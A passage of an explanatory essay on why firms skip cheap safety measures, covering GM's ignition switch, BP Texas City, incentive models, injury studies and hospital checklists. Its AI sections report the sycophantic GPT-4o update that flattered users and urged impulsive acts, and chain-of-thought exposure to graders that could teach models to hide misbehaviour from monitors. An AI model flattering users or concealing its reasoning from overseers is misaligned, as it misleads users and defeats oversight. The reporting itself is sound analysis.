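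The classification mattered because GM had different rules for safety and convenience problems. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, which quotes the Valukas report at length, reports that GM staff consistently said cost should not be a factor once they had identified a safety problem. For a convenience problem, every cent needed a business case. When spending depends on the classification in this way, people who are short of money have a reason to classify a problem as one of convenience. GM was cutting costs hard in those years, and a team whose change affected other models also had to bear the cost for those models.

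Investigators and critics still disagree about whether GM put cost before safety. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, one official, Christy Goldsmith Romero, said that GM rejected the better key "because of the cost". But according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. Valukas's explanation is consistent with both statements. He concluded that engineers did weigh the cost, but only because they had not realised that the fault was dangerous.

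The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* rejects this as damage control. The campaign group points out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over it in 1976. GM's later conduct also makes an honest misunderstanding harder to believe. In 2005 a manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid the federal regulator's attention. In early 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault, and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. It did nothing then about the switch, which also caused loss of power steering and had worse effects. In GM's favour, the regulator had agreed in 2005 that stalls were not necessarily safety issues.

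The 2005 bulletin offered a small remedy, an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. But dealers were to give it only to customers who complained, and a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. In nine years about 430 customers received the insert.

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised the stronger one for new cars, but kept the old part number. Nobody could tell the two apart without opening them, which confused GM's investigators for years. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to begin the recall.

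Fifteen employees then lost their jobs, and GM disciplined five others. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing, reports that GM also appointed a new vice president for vehicle safety, added 35 investigators and started a programme that encouraged staff to report hazards. GM later forfeited $900m to the government and accepted an outside monitor. The penalty was for concealing the defect from 2012 to 2014, not for rejecting the repair in 2005.

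Barra told the hearing that GM now treated stalling caused by a defect as a safety issue. Two days earlier, GM had recalled the 2006 Chevrolet Impala, among other cars, because its key could also slip out of position. An employee had reported the problem in October 2005, after a pothole shut off the Impala she was driving home, and wrote that she was "thinking big recall". It is less clear that the dismissals made such reports more likely. Congresswoman Diana DeGette said a source close to GM had told her that the dismissals had only made staff more afraid of losing their jobs.

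### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that this could raise mental health concerns.

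OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before releasing it. Some of its staff were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but it had not made their work part of its release checks. OpenAI has not said what a sycophancy test would cost, but it was already adding one by 2 May, so the cost was probably small for a company of its size. It could also have delayed the update while somebody looked into its own testers' doubts.

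The people who approved the launch could have done either, and they had some warning. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy. The approvers considered holding the update back because of these remarks alone, but they went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it.

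Those users' approval was poor evidence, because people often like being flattered. The same problem had arisen in training, where OpenAI had begun to reward the model partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so only testing them together could have revealed the problem.

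OpenAI's rules also gave little weight to faults like sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran some tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. If it had tested for sycophancy in the same way, it might have recorded a bad result without delaying the launch.

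Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI definitely should have had tests for sycophancy. Adler also asked what those tests would have shown, and whether the company had really fixed the model. The second question matters because OpenAI's immediate remedy was to bring back an earlier version, which it had not tested for sycophancy either.

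OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It promised to treat faults such as deception, hallucination and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to staff who talk to the model, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version early. The blocking rule is probably the most important, since the decision-makers had known about the testers' unease but given more weight to the metrics.

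### Anthropic, OpenAI and the hidden reasoning

AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing what it is doing. Staff who read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour could then miss them. To prevent this, a company has to hide the reasoning from the grader.

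Anthropic repeatedly failed to keep its models' chain of thought from being exposed to the training signal. Alex Mallen's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published by Redwood Research, collects the company's own disclosures. A technical error caused this exposure in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed. Anthropic had already found a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

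Mallen suggested a simple check, in which somebody reads 100 random samples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that at least one turns up is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998,

so the reader would almost certainly see the fault, provided they knew that it was a fault. For an error in one episode out of 10,000, the chance is only about 1%. To catch those, Mallen proposed an automatic test that alters the reasoning, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and sees whether the score changes.

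Mallen, an outsider, guessed that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would fairly reliably have prevented it. Mallen called this wild speculation. The arithmetic makes the few hours believable. The couple of weeks is harder to judge from outside, and Shah's warning that production systems are more complex than outsiders expect applies here too.

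Mallen also had to guess who could have acted. Many groups were probably building training tasks in parallel, any of them could have made the mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, the check had no owner, like the burning butane at BP's refinery. A reader's comment on Mallen's post quotes a passage from Anthropic's report that fits this guess. The passage traces the 8% error to three areas of training: using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

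A more ordinary reason may be that keeping the models' reasoning readable was not a top priority, because Anthropic did not rely much on it when arguing that its models were safe. Mallen accepted this, and did not take the errors as typical of the company's safety work. The errors are better evidence of how Anthropic handled a secondary safeguard than of how it handles the ones it depends on most. But they recurred after Anthropic had found the first one, and a company can't always know in advance which safeguard it will need.

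In the same post, Mallen praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when a grader can see the model's reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that OpenAI had made the mistake too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI had used the faulty grader in 1.5% of episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

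OpenAI investigated the damage and concluded that it was probably slight. The grader's access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and the company's measure of how well staff could monitor the models stayed fairly constant. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused.

The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be

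0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 0.0015% of the episodes. OpenAI's published checks could miss an effect that small, but training is so extensive that it might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the error had made the models hide anything of this kind.

OpenAI's detector is the clearest improvement from these errors, because it doesn't depend on every team remembering the rule. Anthropic's main contribution was to publish its mistakes in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

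### Cheap measures that leave no scandal

All of these decisions look worse now than they did at the time. In 2005 the fault that turned out to be deadly was one of many complaints GM's engineers had to consider. If 300 complaints had seemed equally minor and each had cost a dollar a car to fix, fixing them all would have added $300 to the cost of every car. Judging the engineers fairly means asking what distinguished this complaint from the others before anyone knew about the deaths.

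There was usually a warning beforehand. During GM's first inquiry, the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued that losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem, and that GM should fix it whatever the cost. He saw that danger without hindsight, since he wasn't thinking of the airbags. OpenAI's testers raised concerns before the GPT-4o update launched, and Anthropic had its own earlier error as a warning. But we don't know how many similar warnings were not followed by harm. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine.

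The cases are also a biased sample. Suppose a group of firms considers 1,000 cheap safety measures, adopts 950, and suffers one public disaster because of the 50 it skipped. Investigators will find that a cheap measure would have prevented the disaster, and they would find the same if the firms had skipped 500. Cases like GM's can therefore show how a firm comes to skip a cheap measure, but not how often firms do it. The California study is much better evidence of how often firms skip them, because the regulator picked the workplaces without waiting for something to go wrong, though the study covers only everyday injuries.

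For the AI companies, our evidence also depends on what they look for and choose to publish. A developer that never checks what its graders can see will have no error to report. OpenAI's record looked better than Anthropic's until OpenAI built its detector.

When a cheap measure works, there is little to notice. GM's stronger switch worked in the newer cars, and for years the main sign of this was that Cobalts from the 2008 model year onwards had a markedly different accident record from the older ones. GM's investigators could not explain the difference because they believed the switch had never changed.

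## How do pay, deadlines and careers draw effort away from safety?

Managers can easily count barrels of petrol or product launches, but successful safety work often has no visible result. Bonuses and promotions tend to depend on what managers can count, so safety effort can fall even in a firm that has never cut its rewards for safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a model of a worker whose tasks are not equally easy to measure.

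### One worker, two tasks

In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort p into production and s into safety. The firm rewards this effort at rates b_p and b_s, which can include promotion prospects and a manager's approval as well as money. The effort costs the worker

(p² + s²)/2 + kps

in fatigue and lost time. The number k describes how far the tasks get in each other's way. If k is zero, they don't interfere at all. If k is positive, the more effort goes into production, the harder it is to fit in safety work, and vice versa.

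The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. An extra unit of safety effort costs s + kp, and an extra unit of production effort costs p + ks, so

s + kp = b_s and p + ks = b_p.

Putting p = b_p − ks into the equation for safety gives

s = (b_s − k·b_p)/(1 − k²),

provided that the worker does some of both. The production reward has a minus sign in front of it, so raising it lowers safety effort. With k = 0.5 and b_s = 0.4, the results are:

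| Reward for production (b_p) | Production effort (p) | Safety effort (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

The reward for safety is the same in every row, so the firm's leaders could truthfully say they had never reduced that reward, even though the worker has stopped doing any safety work.

If the firm could observe safety effort, it could solve the problem by raising b_s to 0.6, which would bring s back to 0.27 even with b_p at 0.8. But it usually has only a rough indicator, such as the number of accidents, which depends partly on luck. A worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay for putting up with this, equal to

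½ × r × b_s² × σ²,

where r is the strength of the dislike and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Raising b_s from 0.4 to 0.6 makes this extra cost 2.25 times as large. When a task can't be measured at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom show, the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the competing task less.

An indicator that covers only part of the safety work causes more trouble. Suppose a firm pays its engineers for every hazard report they file. Filing reports takes time away from investigating hazards, just as production does, so a bigger reward for reports can reduce investigation, the safety work that matters most. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss the same problem in schools that pay teachers according to test scores. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina passed test answers to students to improve her rating.

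For this reason a flat wage can be better than any bonus, even when production is easy to measure. This holds if people will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the firm asks, until a bonus gives them a reason to put all of it into one task. A firm can also separate the jobs, paying some people by results and giving the work that is hard to measure to others. This is a reason to give safety its own staff, but the separation is never complete, because the product team still has to wait for the tests and fix the problems they reveal. Or the firm can use a rule instead of a reward, such as a ban on launching before the tests are finished.

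These results hold only if k is positive. If keeping a machine in good order also makes it easier to run, then k is negative, and paying for production increases safety effort. We therefore need evidence to tell whether pressure to produce harms safety.

### Injuries at firms under financial pressure

Listed companies have a profit target every quarter, set by stock market analysts' forecasts. Missing it even slightly can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell by 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below the forecast.

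Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether workers get hurt when managers strain to reach this target. They matched US injury records for 2002–2011 with company accounts, producing 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms. They report that injury rates were roughly 12% higher at firms that met or just beat the forecast than at other firms (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at the firms that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.

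The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Caskey and Ozel could not observe the pressure directly, so they inferred it from how close a firm came to its forecast. Firms that barely met their forecasts had more injuries than firms that beat them comfortably. If a rush of orders had raised both profits and injuries, without any pressure from the stock market, the firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries.

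A shortage of money seems to have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used US injury data for 2002–2009 and found that firms with more debt had more injuries. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's ratio of debt to assets (roughly the typical difference between firms) went with 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. Injuries were related to debt in the previous two years but not to debt in later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

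Bad management might still explain why firms with more debt have more injuries. So Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unconnected with safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a firm's injury rate by 8.4–11.9%. None of these events was a true experiment, but they affected different firms, so a rival explanation would require the same pattern to arise three times by coincidence.

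An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study's sample was small and that a firm short of money can cut spending in ways that hurt people without breaking any rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports them with evidence from firms that had broken the terms of their loans. Breaking those terms gives creditors more control, and they pressed the firms to cut costs, which made workplaces more dangerous.

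These firms may not have gained from the injuries. Better safety reduces downtime and lawsuits, but these benefits come slowly, and a firm short of cash may turn down investments that would eventually pay off. If so, fining the firm could make the problem worse by taking more of its cash.

### Private equity buyouts

Profit and debt alone do not explain how dangerous a workplace is. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit, yet *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplaces became safer after these buyouts. The study followed workplaces belonging to 244 publicly traded US companies that private equity firms had bought, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1–15.0% relative to their level before the buyout.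 The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted through at least the fourth.

The new owners cut jobs mostly at the safer sites, so closing dangerous ones does not fully explain the fall in injuries. Executives told the researchers that the companies had concentrated on their core business and monitored their operations more closely. Some companies had also rearranged the work so that employees handled things less often. Injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more borrowing, so debt still seemed to reduce safety, but the other changes outweighed its effect.

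Buyouts may also have reduced injuries by freeing managers from quarterly targets, since injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had been following and at those whose shareholders traded often. Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about this speculative, because such companies differ from others in many ways. Private equity firms also choose what they buy, and may prefer companies that are easy to improve. Still, the study is evidence against the view that owners who want profit must get it at the expense of safety. Safety may depend more on how soon owners want profit, and how well they run the company, than on whether they want it.

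### Bonuses for low injury rates

To encourage safety, many firms pay a bonus for a low rate of reported injuries. Workers can help earn it by working carefully, but it takes much less effort to leave a minor injury, such as a cut hand, unreported. If a whole team stands to lose the bonus, colleagues may also discourage the injured worker from reporting.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimated from a 2010 survey that 22% of American manufacturers had bonuses of this kind. Experts and industry officials suspected that the bonuses discouraged injury reporting. GAO found six studies of safety incentives, but only two tested this, and both concluded that there was no relationship. The suspicion is plausible but was based on opinion rather than measurement, and two studies are little evidence against it, particularly since unreported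 injuries are hard to count.

The survey also gave a figure of 14% for schemes that reward behaviour, such as suggesting a safety improvement. These schemes give nobody a reason to hide an injury, though they can produce many trivial suggestions. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, acted on the risk of concealment without firm proof. It already barred firms with injury-rate bonuses from one of the programmes that exempt good employers from routine inspections, and in 2013 it extended the ban to another.

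Under-reporting could also distort the research on financial pressure. If firms that are short of money hide more injuries, the true harm is larger than the studies found. Studies of buyouts could instead overstate improvements in safety, because new owners who demand better figures might get fewer reports rather than fewer injuries. Cohn and colleagues checked for this using surprise inspections, and found that inspectors were less likely to cite workplaces for violations after a buyout.

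### Texas City

Even an accurate injury count can mislead about the risk of disaster, because everyday injuries and disasters have different causes. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire.

BP had worked hard on personal safety, which means preventing falls, burns and vehicle accidents. It had given much less attention to process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control and the equipment that holds them in good repair. According to CBS News, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

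The refinery's bonus scheme encouraged this mistake. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) shows that cost targets determined 50% of the bonus and safety 10%. In 2003–2004 the scheme's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which leaves out deaths. Three workers died at the site in 2004, and BP's managers still increased bonuses there.

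Until 2003, the bonus formula also included the share of process safety tasks that staff completed, such as fixing faults found in an audit. The refinery completed 95% of these tasks in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and its process safety manager pointed out that the rate had fallen since BP removed the measure. Over the same two years, leaks and other accidental releases of material rose from 399 to 607 a year. Yet in July 2004 the refinery reported its best injury rate ever. Executives considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

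The refinery had cut its maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999, well before the bonus formula changed in 2003, so the formula did not cause the equipment to wear out. Those cuts, and the repeated reorganisations in the years that followed, could also explain part of the fall in completed tasks. But BP paid its managers according to a measure that did not reflect the danger, even though it had nearly all the information it needed to see it.

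Managers' career incentives made the problem worse. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees shortly before the explosion reported that managers watched personal safety closely because it counted for or against them. Saving money on equipment maintenance, they reported, was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". This made sense for a manager who expected to move on. Suppose that neglecting a unit adds a 1% chance of an explosion every year. A manager who leaves after two years has about a 98% chance of avoiding an explosion caused by that neglect (0.99² ≈ 0.98), and will have met the budget in both years.

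The incentives made the safer choice harder, but some managers still resisted cuts. When BP ordered its refineries to cut costs by 25% in 1999, the head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. The head of Texas City objected to another 25% cut, planned for 2005, and got less than half of it restored.

Staff lower down may have more to lose by objecting. Most American employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason, but many states forbid firing people for blowing the whistle or claiming compensation for an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that this protection substantially reduced injuries. They credit it with 14% of the fall in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994. Deaths are hard to hide, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain that result.

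### Launch dates and shares at AI companies

The evidence on these pressures is much thinner for AI companies. The most direct evidence concerns deadlines and comes from testers who spoke to journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given the people who assess its models' risks only days to do so. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers had days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats one tester's description of the haste as "reckless".

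Some testers were still complaining in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of the weeks they once had (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Tests of models' hacking skills were also becoming too expensive, because bigger tests need more computing power.

These accounts fit the incentive model well, because a launch date raises the reward for finishing while the reward for finding a problem stays the same. But they don't show how much safety effort the companies lost. A team with better automated tests may learn more in a week than it used to in a month, and satisfied testers had less reason to talk to journalists. It would be useful to compare how many hours people and machines spent testing each model and how many serious faults they missed.

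The effect of pay on safety effort is hard to assess because it depends on details such as how much of the pay comes in shares and what staff must do to win promotion. Kroll and colleagues argue that incentives in organisations shift effort towards improving a system's performance and away from safety, which people think adds cost and delay. They base this on accidents in older industries, not on measurements inside AI companies.

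Owning shares can give staff a reason to cut back on safety work, but also a reason to protect the company from ruin. Suppose an engineer owns $2m of shares in an AI company, and a week of extra testing would reduce the company's value by 0.1%, costing the engineer $2,000. If the testing also lowers the chance of a company-destroying disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the engineer's expected gain is about $2,000, and they break even. However, capped liability limits shareholding staff's interest in safety, just as it limits the company's.

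Promoting employees for launching on time would make them more likely to skip the tests. The company could counter this by promoting people for finding faults, if it could tell serious faults from trivial ones. To judge how these incentives work in practice, outsiders would need to compare teams that have different promotion rules or own different amounts of shares.

### When safety pays

Firms can also have selfish reasons to take care. Workers may demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, and some will leave. A former private equity executive quoted in Blumberg's *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts* said that really good companies recognise that safe workplaces raise morale, reduce turnover and affect wage negotiations. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a firm's value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. They could not rule out other explanations,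 such as good managers raising both safety and profits, but the size of the effect is plausible given the extra wages workers demand for taking risks.

Caskey and Ozel's study offers a more specific test, because it found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries in three settings where injuries had worse consequences for managers. The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, where unions negotiate and enforce safety measures, and in states where injuries led to higher compensation costs. It was also weaker at firms with a lot of government work, since governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. In terms of the model, all three settings raise the reward for safety without depending on the firm's good intentions.

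These rewards work best for harm that outsiders can see. A union or a government awarding a contract can count injuries, but Texas City's injury record would have looked good to both in 2004. An AI company that wants to recruit researchers who worry about safety has a reason to do safety work, but mainly work that applicants can see before they join.

Long-term owners have more reason to care about dangers that take years to appear. An owner who lives near a mine, for example, may know the miners and will probably still be there when the roof needs repair. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in American coal mines deteriorated under publicly traded companies, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. These companies gave up safety for output mostly where shareholders probably found it hardest to know what managers were doing, and in communities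 where the previous private owner had stronger local ties.

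## Why does the same order from the top work in some organisations and fail in others?

Hospitals offer the clearest test, because many of them have introduced the same inexpensive safety measure and recorded what happened to their patients. Two such measures were introduced on a large scale: a set of precautions against infection and a checklist for surgery. Both had very good results at first, but the results were disappointing when a government introduced them more widely.

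### Central lines in Michigan

A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein to give drugs and fluids, but it can also let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, estimated that the resulting infections caused up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units. They tested a programme, mostly in Michigan, that asked staff to do five things every time: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, use sterile clothing and drapes, avoid inserting the line in the groin if possible, and remove lines that the patient no longer needed. The programme required no expensive technology or extra intensive care staff.

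Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 reported data. Their average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a line in) to 1.4 after 16–18 months. In the typical unit it fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. Almost half the units had no data from before the programme, which could have distorted the comparison. But the rate fell further in the 53 units with continuous records, by 85% after statistical adjustment, compared with 66% across all units.

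The programme also shows how much an order from the top can achieve by itself. When it began, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to all 67 chief executives, asking them to stock it. Six weeks later, 56 hospitals stocked the disinfectant, 46 had it in intensive care, and 43 had it in the carts that held the equipment for inserting a line. The letter seems to have worked quickly, but 13 of the 56 hospitals that stocked the disinfectant did not yet have it in the carts, where a doctor would reach for it.

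*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) gives six reasons for Michigan's success in cutting hospital infections, and calls the popular story that a simple checklist did it a myth. The first reason is how units came to join. Forty signed up at first, and others asked to join as word spread, until staying out would have looked bad. Their staff then met at residential workshops of up to 500 people and talked on regular conference calls, which the hospital teams increasingly ran themselves. Staff who had told their peers they would cut infections did not want to be the ones who failed to do it.

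Many intensive care doctors had thought of these infections as a normal part of the work. To change their minds, the programme's leaders told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that low rates were possible, since some units had far fewer infections than others. Every unit then got regular reports comparing its rate with the anonymised rates of the others.

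The checklist mattered partly because it changed who could give orders. A nurse watched the doctor insert the line and could stop the procedure if the doctor skipped a step. Some doctors rang the programme's leaders and accused them of fomenting revolution among nurses. The leaders offered to take calls from any nurse whom a doctor ignored. None rang, but some nurses threatened to, which was very effective. When a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that didn't work they asked the unit to withdraw, though no hospital withdrew.

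So the five precautions came with much of the support that an order usually lacks as it passes through an organisation. Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and each unit had to name a leader who could give about 10% of their time to the project. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed their explanation after the programme had succeeded, and two of the five researchers had helped to run it. Nobody had observed the units during the programme, so it is hard to tell which of the six reasons for its success were essential.

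### The same programme in England

From April 2009 to March 2011, a government agency in England tried to repeat the result in more than 200 intensive care units, through a programme called Matching Michigan. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group of units to 1.48 across all of them, so by this measure England matched Michigan.

However, the English units joined in four groups at different times, so those still waiting could be compared with those that had taken part. When each new group joined, its infection rate was already close to the level the previous group had reached after taking part. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at a similar rate. The decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Much of the improvement might therefore have happened without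 the programme, although waiting units could read about the methods and may have started using them early.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) draws on about 910 hours of observation in 19 units while the programme ran. Of the 17 that took part, staff in one said the programme had transformed their care, and staff in five said it had boosted work they were already doing. Staff in the other 11 gave it little credit, though some of those units had excellent hygiene. The government had been promoting nearly the same precautions since 2007, and the main new advice was to wear hats and masks.

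Other parts of the programme barely reached the wards. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist while inserting a line, not afterwards as a record, and only two always used it that way. Three units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. Each group of units met only twice, for short training events, and the organisers gave up on conference calls because few people joined. Some staff suspected that the government would use their data to shame them. Some hospital executives took an interest only when figures were missing, which convinced staff that the programme's main purpose was to collect data.

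Infection data also had opposite effects in different units. In the transformed unit, the data showed a high infection rate that nobody had suspected, which shocked the staff into action. Elsewhere, doctors dismissed high rates as bad data or took low rates as proof that they had nothing to change, sometimes when the counting was too careless to support either conclusion. England let each unit decide how to collect its figures, whereas Michigan had relied on infection-control staff from outside the units. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later surveillance study, notes that English units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections; a unit that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections.

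England also had less room to improve. Michigan's average rate fell by 6.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, but England's first group started at only 3.7, so even eliminating every infection would have produced a smaller fall.

The English results also make Michigan's look less certain, because Michigan had no comparison group and some of its improvement may have been part of a wider decline. But there is independent evidence that the programme helped. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a comparison of 95 participating hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more at the participating hospitals, though deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. They also cite a randomised trial elsewhere, in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the background trend. It seems most likely that the programme works when staff carry out most of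 it, and that few English units either needed it or carried out most of it.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tried it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). From July 2010, Ontario's government made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with three months after (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

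| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

It is too strong to say, as people often do, that the checklist failed in Ontario. The odds of death were 9% lower afterwards, with a margin of error from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range rules out anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller benefit that would still be worth having. A fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, if real, would save about 60 lives in every 100,000 operations. By a standard calculation, a study would need roughly 210,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in deaths, about twice as many as Ontario had. Results from a single hospital would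 be even less informative, because the median hospital did 654 operations in the first period, and fewer than five deaths would be expected among them.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But the gap remains even for the Ontario patients who stayed in hospital. Their death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%.

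A better explanation may be how much of the checklist people carried out. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, the support of its administrators and a full-time data collector, and introduced the checklist in no more than four operating rooms. The researchers visited every site and told each local leader where the hospital's practice was deficient. Even with this help, the share of patients who received all six basic safety steps the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

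Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals, by contrast, later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes the doubts of Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial accompanying the Ontario study. A coordinator can record a checklist as complete when the surgeon has mumbled through it, and publishing the figures gave hospitals a reason to count leniently. But 97 of the 101 hospitals had run special training or provided other support, so it would be unfair to assume that Ontario only did paperwork.

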